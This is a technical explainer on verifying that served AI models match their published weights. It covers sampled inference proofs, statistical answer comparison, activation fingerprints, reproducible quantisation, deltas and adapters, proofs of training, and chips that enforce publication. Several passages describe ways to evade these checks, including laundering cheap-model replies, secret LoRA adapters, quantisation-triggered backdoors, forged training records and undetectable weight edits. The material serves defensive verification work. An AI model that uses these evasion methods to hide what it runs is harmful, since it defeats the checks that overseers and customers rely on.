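Several projects reduce the computation needed by accepting weaker evidence. Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project not from Anthropic, lets the operator serve the ordinary floating-point model. While the model runs, added software records the inputs and outputs of its steps. The operator later commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within normal rounding error. Because each step starts from its own recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up across steps.

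If at least half of the steps in a computation are wrong, one randomly sampled step misses the errors with a probability of at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss them with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song needs this many samples because the operator could keep preparing new versions of a proof until the random samples missed the errors. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the operator's chance of success would be below 2⁻⁴⁰. The system samples three kinds of step separately, for a total of 315 samples.

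At this setting, an operator can skip just under half of the computation in every answer without ever failing the check. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the looser limit is enough to catch the usual ways to save money, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong. In Song's measurements, quantising all the matrix multiplications made 68% of them wrong. Proving is still slow. The latest version took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and its zero-knowledge property is not fully proved.

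The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass propose CommitLLM, a related system for open models. The operator serves the model on GPUs as usual and commits to data that an auditor can check later. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how methods that hide a customer's prompt from the operator can also be used to check the computation. For a single pass through Llama-2-7B, one of its protocols was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method, but it doesn't give the same guarantees.

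### Comparing answers with a local copy

If the model is open, a customer can check the operator's claim without the operator's cooperation. The customer runs the published weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to it and to the operator's service, and tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. Comparing a single answer from each isn't enough, because sampling is random and the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

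Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) is an early example. Their test uses a measure of how alike two texts are, which can be as simple as counting the positions where they agree. It then computes

D = (average likeness within the service's answers) + (average likeness within the local answers) − 2 × (average likeness between the two sets)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the difference between them, D, should be close to zero. The tester runs the local model many times to learn how large D gets by chance, and raises an alarm only if the service's value is unusually large. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and flagged 11 of them as differing from Meta's published weights. With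 a false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two honest services would have failed by chance.

A failed check doesn't show that anyone cheated, because a wrong input template or different settings also change the answers, as Moonshot AI found with Kimi K2. Checks can also miss close copies of a model. The text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained, for example, missed quantised copies.

Occasional swaps are even harder to catch. If the operator uses another model for a share f of its answers, the distribution of answers differs from the claimed model's by only f times as much as it would in a complete swap, and the number of answers needed to detect the swap grows roughly as 1/f². Detecting a swap in 5% of answers therefore takes about 400 times as many answers as detecting a complete one. A customer might never buy that many, and the operator could recognise the repeated prompts and send them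 all to the claimed model.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that it had tuned to please voters. Testers could probably have caught this by giving the same prompts to the entry and to a local copy of the released model, then comparing the answers. They might have needed few samples, because tuning for a different style of answer should change the text much more than careful quantisation does. The comparison would have shown that the two models differed, but not why.

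A proof of inference would have helped only if someone had also checked its commitment against the published weights. Meta could have committed to the customised version and proved that every answer came from it. Anyone who then computed the commitment from the published weights would have got a different value. A ranking site could use this check by requiring a commitment with each entry and attaching a model's score to its public release only if the commitment matches the published weights.

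### Fingerprints and reruns

Testers can learn much more from each answer if the operator supplies extra data. *TOPLOC*, published in 2025, uses a model's activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. For 32 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, the operator compresses 262 KB of final activations into a 258-byte fingerprint, which keeps enough detail to allow for small rounding differences. A checker with the same weights processes the prompt and answer in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer, and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

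In its tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. For a 1,024-token reply, the fingerprints would take up about 8 KB, compared with 18.78 MB for FlashProve's proof.

However, the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could generate a reply with a cheap model, then run the published model over the finished text to get genuine activations, which Song calls "laundering". This saves less money than a simple swap, but one pass over a finished text still costs less than writing it token by token.

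DiFR (2025) addresses this by checking the choice of each token. The operator and the checker agree on the seed, the starting value for the random draws. The checker then reruns the published model over the reply and checks whether it would have drawn the same tokens. Rounding differences occasionally change a draw, so the test measures how far each token was from the expected choice instead of rejecting the reply at the first mismatch. DiFR reports separating 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A laundered reply should fail, because a cheap model would often draw other tokens.

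Song points out that these methods work only for someone who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Anyone can get the weights of a public model, but the operator still has to reveal any instructions it added to the prompt, and the checker needs a machine that can run the model. Few customers have a machine that can run a model as large as Kimi K2, so most would depend on an auditor who could read their prompts.

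### Cost, trust and strength of evidence

| Method | Extra cost | What the customer has to trust | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Under a tenth of GPU time in the OpenPcc tests | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | The machine runs software set up to accept only these weights |
| Full proof of inference | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time for FlashProve, 41 to 50 times for Sable | The cryptography and the verifier program | A whole-number copy of the model gave this answer, or one token of it under FlashProve's default |
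| Sampled proof (Song) | 450 seconds for a model of 0.6 billion weights | The cryptography, the verifier program and the rounding limits | Less than a set share of the computation was wrong |
| Rerun with the same seed (DiFR) | One pass by the checker | The checker | These weights very probably wrote this answer |
| Activation fingerprint (TOPLOC) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass by the checker | The checker | These weights very probably processed this text |
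| Statistical comparison | Many paid requests and a local copy | That the operator treats testers like other customers | The service usually behaves like the published model |

For a public model, rerunning is the most efficient check if the operator will share its seeds and full prompts. It gives nearly as much certainty about each answer as a proof, and takes about as much compute as the original run. Proofs of inference are worth the extra compute mainly when the weights are secret or the parties can't agree on anyone to do the rerun.

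Customers could routinely use the methods that need little computation and ask for a proof only when they dispute an answer. But under FlashProve's strict rule or Sable's, the operator would have to serve the whole-number version of the model from the beginning. Even an honest operator that had served the ordinary floating-point model would often be unable to prove its answer.

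## What about compressed copies, fine-tunes, training updates and source code?

People who run an open model on their own computer usually run a quantised (compressed) copy, and some operators serve one too. A check that only compares digests rejects a careful 4-bit copy of Kimi K2 just as it rejects a version that somebody has secretly retrained. To tell the two apart, a checker has to reproduce the file from the published weights, either by repeating the compression and comparing the results or, for a retrained model, by adding the changes that training made, if the developer has published them.

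### Rebuilding a quantised copy

Programmers already check software this way. Debian, a version of Linux, has made over 96% of its packages reproducible, so anyone who compiles their source code gets the same bytes that Debian distributes. Liu and Tsai asked how many quantised models would pass such a test. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 that used GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Two contained no weight files, which left 198.

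To rebuild a compressed copy, a stranger needs the source weights, the version of the quantisation program, and details of the machine and compiler settings used. Many copies also depend on a calibration file, which the maker produces by running the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. The program can then store those weights more accurately.

None of the 198 repositories recorded all of this. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler settings or the type of processor, so a publisher would have to write them on the model's web page. Nineteen pages named the release of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, processor type and settings. The sources were easier to find. Liu and Tsai found both the full-precision weights and any calibration file for 148 repositories. This is an upper bound, because for a copy of a fine-tuned model they accepted the weights of its parent.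 The number fell to 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights.

They then tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only what the model pages disclosed, they got one of the eight files right. When they supplied two omitted details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the usual kind in desktop computers and servers, and five matched on an Arm processor. Two of the Arm failures were trivial: a few blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value. (The comparison covers the weights but not the file header, because the program writes a local file path there.)

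One omitted detail was the format of each tensor. In the newer Qwen models, this publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, so the program's standard preset for the label "Q4_K_M" does not reproduce the formats. A rebuilder can read them from the header of the finished file. Liu and Tsai could rebuild none of the publisher's 23 copies of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from the label alone, but could rebuild all of them once they had set the formats.

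The other detail was how the compiler handles a multiplication followed by an addition. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If the compiler fuses the two steps, the processor rounds only at the end and gets 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088. llama.cpp does many such calculations to find the best scale for each block of weights. A tiny difference can lead to a different scale, which changes the numbers in the file.

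In one test, turning fusion off made each of the four formats identical on Arm and x86. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, barely changed, from 10.744 to 10.750. A proposed change to turn fusion off by default was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

The eighth file, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, was made with an older software release that tailors its code to the machine compiling it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the closest matched 170 of 339 tensors. They also tested the step before quantisation, in which the publisher converts the developer's files to GGUF. They got identical weights, but tested only one model, whose 4-bit copy they could not rebuild. Their trial therefore did not confirm every step from the developer's checkpoint to the 4-bit file for any model.

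### Why a near match is not enough

A checker who accepts a copy that differs slightly from the rebuilt one may miss some tampering. In a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, an honest rebuild with another compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, nearly all by tiny amounts. Random tampering usually makes larger changes, so a statistical test can catch much of it. But a checker who doesn't know which machine made the copy has to tolerate more variation, and Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random edits could then go unnoticed.

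Deliberate edits are harder to catch. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistics detected the change. Rebuilding a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks, and if 100 of them are false, a checker must rebuild about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Requiring an exact match of the whole file avoids these problems.

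### What a manifest has to record

To link a copy to its source, someone has to repeat the conversion, because neither the developer's signature nor the copier's shows that one file came from the other. Liu and Tsai propose that the copier sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the work and enter signed results in a transparency log, so ordinary users could rely on them without rebuilding anything.

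| The manifest records | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | Otherwise nobody knows which version the copier started from. |
| Format of each tensor | Without it, none of the 23 copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B matched. |
| Digest of the calibration file | Recomputing the file from the same text gave slightly different values, which changed 141 of 335 tensors. |
| Program release, compiler settings and processor type | Without the right ones, half the tensors of the older 7B copy did not match. |
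| Vocabulary, input template and descriptive fields | These can change the model's answers even if every weight matches. |

The copier also has to publish the calibration file itself, since a digest alone would not let anyone use it.

Even a perfect rebuild cannot show that the source weights are harmless. Researchers have demonstrated an attack, called Mind the Gap, in which a publisher prepares full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantises them. The quantisation is done correctly, so a rebuilder would get the same harmful copy. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantisation, which runs on ordinary processors, and they expect that some GPU methods may not give repeatable results. For those methods, an enclave could sign a statement that a certain program had turned one file into the other, but the checker would have to trust the chip maker.

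### Publishing the difference

Nobody can rebuild a fine-tuned model from its base alone, because the further training added something new. The delta supplies what is missing. Suppose a model has four weights:

old weights: (0.50, −1.25, 2.00, 0.75)

delta: (0.25, 0.00, −0.50, −0.10)

new weights: (0.75, −1.25, 1.50, 0.65)

Anyone who has two of these lists can compute the third, so a developer who publishes the base and the delta also lets outsiders compute the new weights. A public record needs the digests of all three. An outsider downloads the base and the delta, checks their digests, adds the delta to the base and checks the digest of the result. For example, the developer of Cursor's Composer could publish a delta in this way, and outsiders could then rebuild Composer from the public Kimi K2.5. If the further training also changed the vocabulary or template, outsiders would need those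 files too.

Rounding can make the addition give the wrong weight. Suppose numbers are stored to three significant digits and training changes a weight from 1.23 to 0.0456. The difference is −1.1844, which rounds to −1.18, and 1.23 − 1.18 gives 0.05, not 0.0456. The subtraction is exact if the two numbers have the same sign and neither is more than twice the other (Sterbenz's lemma). Light fine-tuning probably keeps most weights within that range, but a single wrong bit in any of the others would change the digest.

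A developer can avoid the problem by working on the stored bits instead of the numbers. If a weight's bits change from 01101100 to 01101001, the delta is 00000101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Flipping those bits in the old weight always gives the exact new weight.

Alternatively, the developer can list the positions and new values of the weights that changed. Miahi and Belilovsky used this method in a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. They found that a single training step often left more than 99% of the stored weights unchanged, because most changes were so small that rounding removed them. Their method cut an update from 14 GB to about 108 MB. A long fine-tune changes far more weights, and its delta can be nearly as large as the model, so the developer might as well publish the new weights in full.

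### Low-rank adapters

Many fine-tunes are small from the start. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer leaves the base weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the delta:

W′ = W + s·B·A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B be the column (1, 2), let A be the row (3, −1), and let s be 0.1. The product B·A has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), so the new matrix, W + s·B·A, has the rows (1.3, 1.9) and (3.6, 3.8). In a real model, a matrix might be 4,096 by 4,096, with about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) describes a change to all of them with 131,072 numbers, which is 128 times fewer.

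An operator can merge the adapter into the base or keep it separate and add its contribution while the model runs. The two methods can give different outputs because merging rounds the combined weights. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to a weight of 1.23 gives 1.234, which rounds back to 1.23, so merging erases a change that a separate adapter would still apply. Merging into a quantised copy loses even more detail. The public record therefore has to include the digests of the base and the adapter, how the operator combines them, and at what precision.

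Adapters also create a loophole for checks on the base. An operator could load base weights that match their Merkle root and then attach a secret adapter from another file. A disk check on the base would pass because those files are unchanged, and a rule that required only published base weights would also miss the adapter. The attested software therefore has to check adapters too or refuse to load them.

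### Chains of updates

A developer that updates a model every week could publish one full copy and then a series of deltas. Suppose a single weight starts at 10 and changes by +2, −5 and +1, so it goes to 12, then 7, then 8. If the developer withholds the second delta, outsiders can follow the weight only as far as 12. They can't use the third delta, even though it is public, because they don't know what to add it to. One missing delta makes every later version unavailable, even if the log contains each version's digest.

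An outsider can use a later full copy to recover a missing delta. If the developer publishes the final value, 8, the outsider can subtract the third delta to get 7, then subtract 12 to get the missing −5. This works exactly with bit-level deltas. A developer could therefore publish a full copy every few months, which would also spare new users from downloading hundreds of deltas.

Each log entry should contain the digests of the previous version, the delta and the new version, so that everyone applies the deltas in the same order. Because of rounding, adding two small deltas one after the other can give a different result from adding their sum. Each change to a weight might be rounded away when added alone, but not when the two are combined first.

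### Projects that train in public

A few projects already share updates during training, because the work is spread over computers owned by different people. They have to check the updates, since any participant might be careless or dishonest.

One example is Templar, a project that pays participants through a blockchain. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin et al., 2025) describes how it trained a model with 1.2 billion weights. Each participant trains on assigned data, compresses the proposed update and uploads it to storage that others can read. Validators then apply the update to their own copy of the model and measure whether the model's predictions improve, both on the assigned data and on other data chosen at random. If the update helps no more on the assigned data than on the random data, the participant may have copied someone else's work.

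When Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 in 2025, a central group of machines updated the weights and sent each new version to contributors through relay servers. Contributors compared the digest of the weights they received with the one the trainer had announced, then used the model to write answers for the next round of training. They returned each answer with a TOPLOC fingerprint, which let Prime Intellect check that the right version had processed it.

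Templar's validators check whether an update is useful, and Prime Intellect checks whether contributors are running the current model. An outsider who wants to rebuild the final weights needs every update the project accepted, in order, and the rule for combining them, so somebody has to keep the updates after training has moved on. With that archive, the outsider doesn't need to know whether each participant computed their updates honestly, because combining the accepted updates gives the same weights either way.

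### Did the published code and data produce these weights?

Some developers also publish their training code and data, but an outsider can't tell from reading them whether they produced the weights. For example, the developer might have left out a dataset it had no right to use, or secretly fine-tuned the model after the published run ended.

Repeating the whole training run to check the weights would cost too much for the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. An ordinary repeat also would not produce the same weights, because small rounding differences on the GPUs grow over many steps.

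Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the work by testing only parts of the run. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings and the order of the data. A verifier picks some intervals, retrains from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the trainer's. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record should take at least as much computation as honest training. But accepting approximate matches leaves room for cheating, and Fang and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that attackers could forge records with a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries had needed.

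Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added a test based on memorization. A language model predicts a text better just after training on it, and part of the improvement fades as training continues. If the trainer's claim to have used certain data between two checkpoints is true, the second checkpoint should predict that data unusually well. The test takes much less computation than retraining, and it caught the forgeries known at the time in experiments on small language models such as GPT-2. It works best for detecting data that the trainer falsely claims to have used. A small amount of secret extra data is harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know what to test.

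### Retraining with identical results

The verifier no longer needs a tolerance if both sides can get exactly the same bits. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this across different types of GPU for models of up to 117 million weights. The trainer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded values close to a boundary. The auditor follows that record to round the same way.

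On identical hardware, the trainer can choose software that always adds numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this added 1.6% to 8.2% to the time for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. Keeping the order fixed is harder in the largest runs, which often divide a single layer among several GPUs. Making the exchange between those GPUs repeatable with current software cuts its speed by 64% to 89%, so the researchers propose writing a replacement.

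If the code, data and checkpoints are all public, many people can share the work of checking a training run by exact retraining. Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 intervals and publishes the complete state of training at the end of each. A volunteer can retrain any one interval and compare the digest of the result with that of the published state. If 100 intervals are false, 30 random tests miss them all with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if only one is false, 30 tests miss it 97% of the time, and one interval might be enough to plant a backdoor. Volunteers would have to retrain all 1,000 intervals to rule this out. They could work at the same time, since each interval starts from a published state, but together they would need about as much computing as the original run.

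### A design for proving training in zero knowledge

Volunteers can't repeat the training if the data is secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design in which the trainer proves that it followed a committed procedure without revealing the data, the weights or the model's architecture. Nobody has built it. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The steps are:

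1. Before training, the trainer publishes one digest that covers the architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights.
2. At every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer. The trainer publishes them in a chain, so it can't alter them later.
3. Recording devices on the network hash the messages that pass between the machines. Without these independent records, a trainer could invent a consistent set of roots for a run that never took place.
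4. An auditor picks a step at random. The trainer reloads the weights it saved at that step and repeats the computation.
5. A program then proves that the repeated numbers match the published roots, and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. Earlier systems for proving training first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, as FlashProve does for inference. One of those systems, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of adapter training for a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take nearly three days. That might be acceptable for a small fine-tune, but a full training run takes far more steps and changes all the weights.

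Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the trainer's extra costs would be about 2% to 10% of the price of the run, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of this pays for making the training repeatable. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge methods was about 500,000 times the cost of ordinary training. The new estimate is far lower, but it leaves out the cost of producing the proofs and extrapolates from tests on much smaller models.

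Storage could add to the cost. The weights for one step take up about 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps needs 81 TB, which is modest for a large data centre. Keeping 10,000 steps would take 8.1 PB. If an auditor may ask about any step in the run, the trainer has to keep the weights from every step or be able to recompute them exactly from occasional checkpoints.

The design comes with a list of 13 open problems. A central one is matching numbers in the computation to messages on the network. The recording devices also can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The current version does not cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models such as Kimi K2 that use only some of their weights for each token. Proving only the pre-training would establish little about a finished chatbot, since developers usually train it further before release.

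Much of this machinery is unnecessary for an open model with open data, because the trainer has nothing to hide and anyone can check an interval of the training by rerunning it. The zero-knowledge design better suits a developer that publishes weights but has to keep some data private, such as medical records or licensed books. In either case, somebody still has to check that the proven run's final weights have the same digest as the published ones.

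### When the system is larger than the weights

An AI service usually adds other parts to its model, such as hidden instructions, content filters and code that decides what to do with the output. These parts can matter a lot, as in the recommendation engine that chooses posts for the "For You" feed, which users of the social network X see by default. According to the notes to the May 2026 release of xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the engine gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the site, then ranks them all with a model based on Grok, xAI's language model.

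Models of this sort can estimate how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, and separate settings determine how much each reaction counts. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and gives post B 6% and 5%. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.11, so A ranks first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.56, so B ranks first. The model's weights and their digest are the same in both cases.

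X published its code in stages, and the first releases left out much of what an outsider would need to check it. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the code released in January 2026 did not offer the kind of transparency that would help people understand how X works. Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that an early release appeared to lack the settings for ranking posts, and that X was probably using a specialised model instead of the published Grok. The May release added a version of the engine that outsiders could run. An independent analysis of that release, also called *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes three services that build the feed together, directed by a central component called Home Mixer, so an outsider would have to check more than the model.

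The August release included much more. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X published the ranking code and the filters for problematic content under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them. The release also included the model's configuration and the values that determine how much each signal counts, and the published code grew to roughly 10 to 15 times its earlier size, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot.

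Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, helped with the release at the invitation of SpaceXAI, the company that develops Grok. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) writes that releasing only the running weights could have created a risk of fraud and "would not even pin which system was released". Scammers could presumably have tested their posts against the model before publishing them. The weights alone don't identify the system because two systems with the same weights can rank posts differently if their settings or filters differ.

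Publishing the other parts still doesn't show that X's servers use them. In July 2026, TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched the published code. Such a review would have to be repeated or continuous, because the company can change a setting the day after the reviewers leave. Bell (2026) reports in Engadget that X is also testing a tool that shows users whether X has limited the reach of their posts, but users have to trust X's answer.

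A company in X's position could sign one manifest for the whole system, with digests of the model, code, filters and ranking settings, and log a new version whenever any of them changed. Attested servers could then run only what was in the latest manifest. An auditor could also replay a sample of recommendations and compare the results. Replaying them would require the user's history and the posts available at that moment, so the company could not simply publish everything needed for the test. Users might let an auditor replay their feeds.

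Tang recommends related steps for AI models in general, and compares them with the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components and their digests. Developers would include a digest in the name of each model version they deploy, so that customers could tell whether today's "Model 4.5" is the same as yesterday's. They would run safety tests inside an enclave that records complete transcripts and digests of the inputs. They would also deposit an exact copy of the deployed system with a third party, with an agreed condition for publishing it later, such as public models having overtaken it on every risk that people track. Until then, outsiders would not have the weights, but proofs of inference could show that particular answers came from the deposited model. Outsiders would depend on the third party to release the files when the condition was met, and could then check the digests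 and the old transcripts themselves.

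## Could chips refuse to run models that have not been published?

None of the checks described so far would stop a developer from running a secret model on its own machines. In 2026, andrekramermsc proposed Verified Open Weights, a scheme in which advanced chips would do this. Before running a model, a chip would compute a checksum (here, a digest) of its weights. It would run or train the model only if the developer had openly published the weights, or the deltas from any further training. Continued training would also need approval from several parties, for example three.

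The writer objects that the public currently relies on companies' promises or on central licensing, and calls both "dangerous single points of failure". The writer argues that central control would only move the problem, because people would then have to worry about the controlling institution's aims. Rules that exist only in software are, in the writer's view, too easy to bypass. The scheme's compulsory openness is meant as a third option, between corporate secrecy and an indefinite pause in AI development, though the writer concedes that it would not guarantee safe AI.

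Tinfoil already does roughly what the writer suggests as a modest first step, which is to confirm that an open model is the published one. A chip that refuses to run unpublished models would have to solve several problems that Tinfoil can avoid.

### How would a chip recognise a model?

A chip stores weights as numbers in memory and cannot distinguish them from the other numbers there, which include customers' text, intermediate results and, on some machines, graphics. The chip could rely on software to label the weights, but then people could evade the rule by mislabeling them.

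In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a design that would give more information about what an AI chip is computing. It puts a small "guarantee processor" on or beside each chip, inside a sealed enclosure. The owner's software declares every operation, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of each result to check the declaration. Together, the declarations form a graph that shows where each block of numbers came from.

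Weights should be fairly easy to find in such a graph, because a model uses the same large blocks of data for every request while the customers' text changes. A rule could require every large block that the chip reuses to match a published digest. Someone would have to define "large" and "reuses" exactly, and anything below the thresholds would go unchecked.

The bytes loaded onto the chips also have to match the published ones. A model like Kimi K2 is spread over several chips, so each chip would check its own share against the Merkle root. If the serving program compresses the weights while loading them, the guarantee processor would have to account for that conversion too, or accept only the published format.

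Another difficulty is that in models like Kimi K2, the weights used depend on the token, so the software can't declare the whole computation in advance and has to declare each operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 KB of records per second for each chip. If 100,000 chips worked on one job and each kept the full record, every copy would grow by 1 GB per second. A publication rule might need much less data, since a chip can check the weights in its own memory without information about the other chips.

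A simpler option is to let people use the chip only through an approved set of commands, one of which loads a model and checks its digest. This makes the check more reliable, but researchers could run only the kinds of model that the commands allow. If the commands included general arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, people could use those commands to build a model and skip the check.

### Who would tell the chip that a model is public?

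A chip can't check for itself whether a model is publicly available, because its owner controls its network connection and could direct it to a private copy of the download page. The chip would have to rely on auditors who had downloaded the model and signed a statement containing the model's digest, much as a browser relies on signed promises from certificate logs.

Petrie and Aarne give a short program for accepting signed approvals. They wrote it for updates to the chip's own rules, but it would work for models too. The chip holds the public keys of n authorised signers. It computes the item's digest and checks the signatures one by one, ignoring any from an unknown signer or from one it has already counted. It accepts the item once it has found k valid signatures.

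If k of n signers must approve a model, k dishonest signers can get a secret model accepted, and any n − k + 1 signers can block a public one by refusing to sign. If there are three signers and all must sign, a secret model needs three dishonest signers, but any one of them can block a public model. If two of the three signatures are enough, it takes two signers to do either. With five signers and a threshold of three, it takes three. A "three-party quorum" could mean either three of three or three of five.

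Approvals probably have to expire, because otherwise a developer could publish a model, collect the signatures and then delete the files. Petrie and Aarne describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. The chip uses a secure clock or a count of processor cycles to determine when its licence has run out. The licence can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. An isolated data centre could receive licences over a data diode, a one-way link that lets data in but not out.

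With three-month licences, a developer who deleted the files the day after approval could keep using the model for almost three months. Daily licences would shorten this period, but a one-day failure at the licensing office could then stop chips around the world. If the auditors sign only after several unrelated organisations have mirrored the complete files, the developer can no longer make the model unavailable by deleting its own copy, so the approval could be permanent. *Part III* of the flexHEG report (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests something similar for models that authorities have confirmed to be safe, which could be irrevocably allowed on every chip.

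### Training before there is anything to publish

A new model's weights start as random numbers, and each step of training changes them. A chip that ran only published weights would have to stop after the first step, because the new weights would be unpublished. The rule therefore has to allow some work on unpublished weights, and the approvals for continued training could limit how much. The developer would train for a fixed interval and publish the resulting weights. The approvers would download them, check the digest and sign a permit for the next interval.

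Short intervals would require publishing a lot of data. A trillion weights at 16 bits take up 2 TB. If a developer published them every hour during a 60-day run, that would make 1,440 copies, or about 2.9 PB. Each copy would take almost four and a half hours to download at 1 Gbit/s, so the approvers would need a much faster connection to keep up. Weekly publication would reduce the total to about 18 TB, but the developer would always have up to a week of secret training.

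Reinforcement learning makes the rule harder to write. The model has to produce answers with its newest weights so that the trainer can score the answers, so the chip must be allowed to run an unpublished model as well as train it. A company could then secretly offer the model as a service and describe this as training. To tell the two apart, the guarantee processor would have to check whether the answers were used to update the weights. Petrie and Aarne list detecting reinforcement learning among the problems researchers still have to solve.

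A developer could instead commit to the weights during training and publish them only at the end. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives sample rules for a treaty between rival states. Developers would commit to every checkpoint without revealing it, and could deploy a system, even internally, only once it was on an approved list. If the list contained only published models, this would come close to Verified Open Weights without the hourly uploads. Secret models would still exist during training, but the log would record how many there were and when they existed.

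Students and hobbyists need an exemption, since few people would publish every failed experiment. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing any computation on a small cluster with a limited network connection. The limit on the cluster would be roughly what a malicious user could assemble from consumer chips anyway.

### How far the hardware has got

Nobody appears to sell an AI chip that checks whether a model is public. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed open-source mechanisms for AI chips that would resist tampering, even by governments. Petrie and Aarne wanted these mechanisms ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres then being planned.

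That no longer looks achievable with chips that have the mechanism built in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, it would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

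Adding parts to existing chips could be faster, taking perhaps two to four years if everything fits together easily. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which carries data between servers and which other companies can already make. Ammann and Dalrymple describe a related rule, under which hardware would block training above a set amount of computation unless the developer had a valid licence. That rule would be easier to enforce than a publication rule, because hardware can count operations without identifying the model.

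The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. For checking past use, tampering only has to leave marks that an inspector can find, but a chip that must refuse a model has to disable itself before an attacker gets through the enclosure. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. The enclosures of those devices would need adapting to AI chips, which give off a lot of heat.

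Work in 2026 was still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes AI verification as a newly emerged field. Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* (2026) page presents a project to build open chips whose users can confirm that they work as intended without trusting the manufacturer. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion: states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort that included designing and installing special hardware. That conclusion is about checking whether others follow the rules, and a chip that enforces them needs stronger protection.

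### A rule covers only the chips that have it

Even a perfect chip can only provide evidence about what runs on it, so it doesn't solve the exclusivity problem, and someone still has to know where all the other capable chips are.

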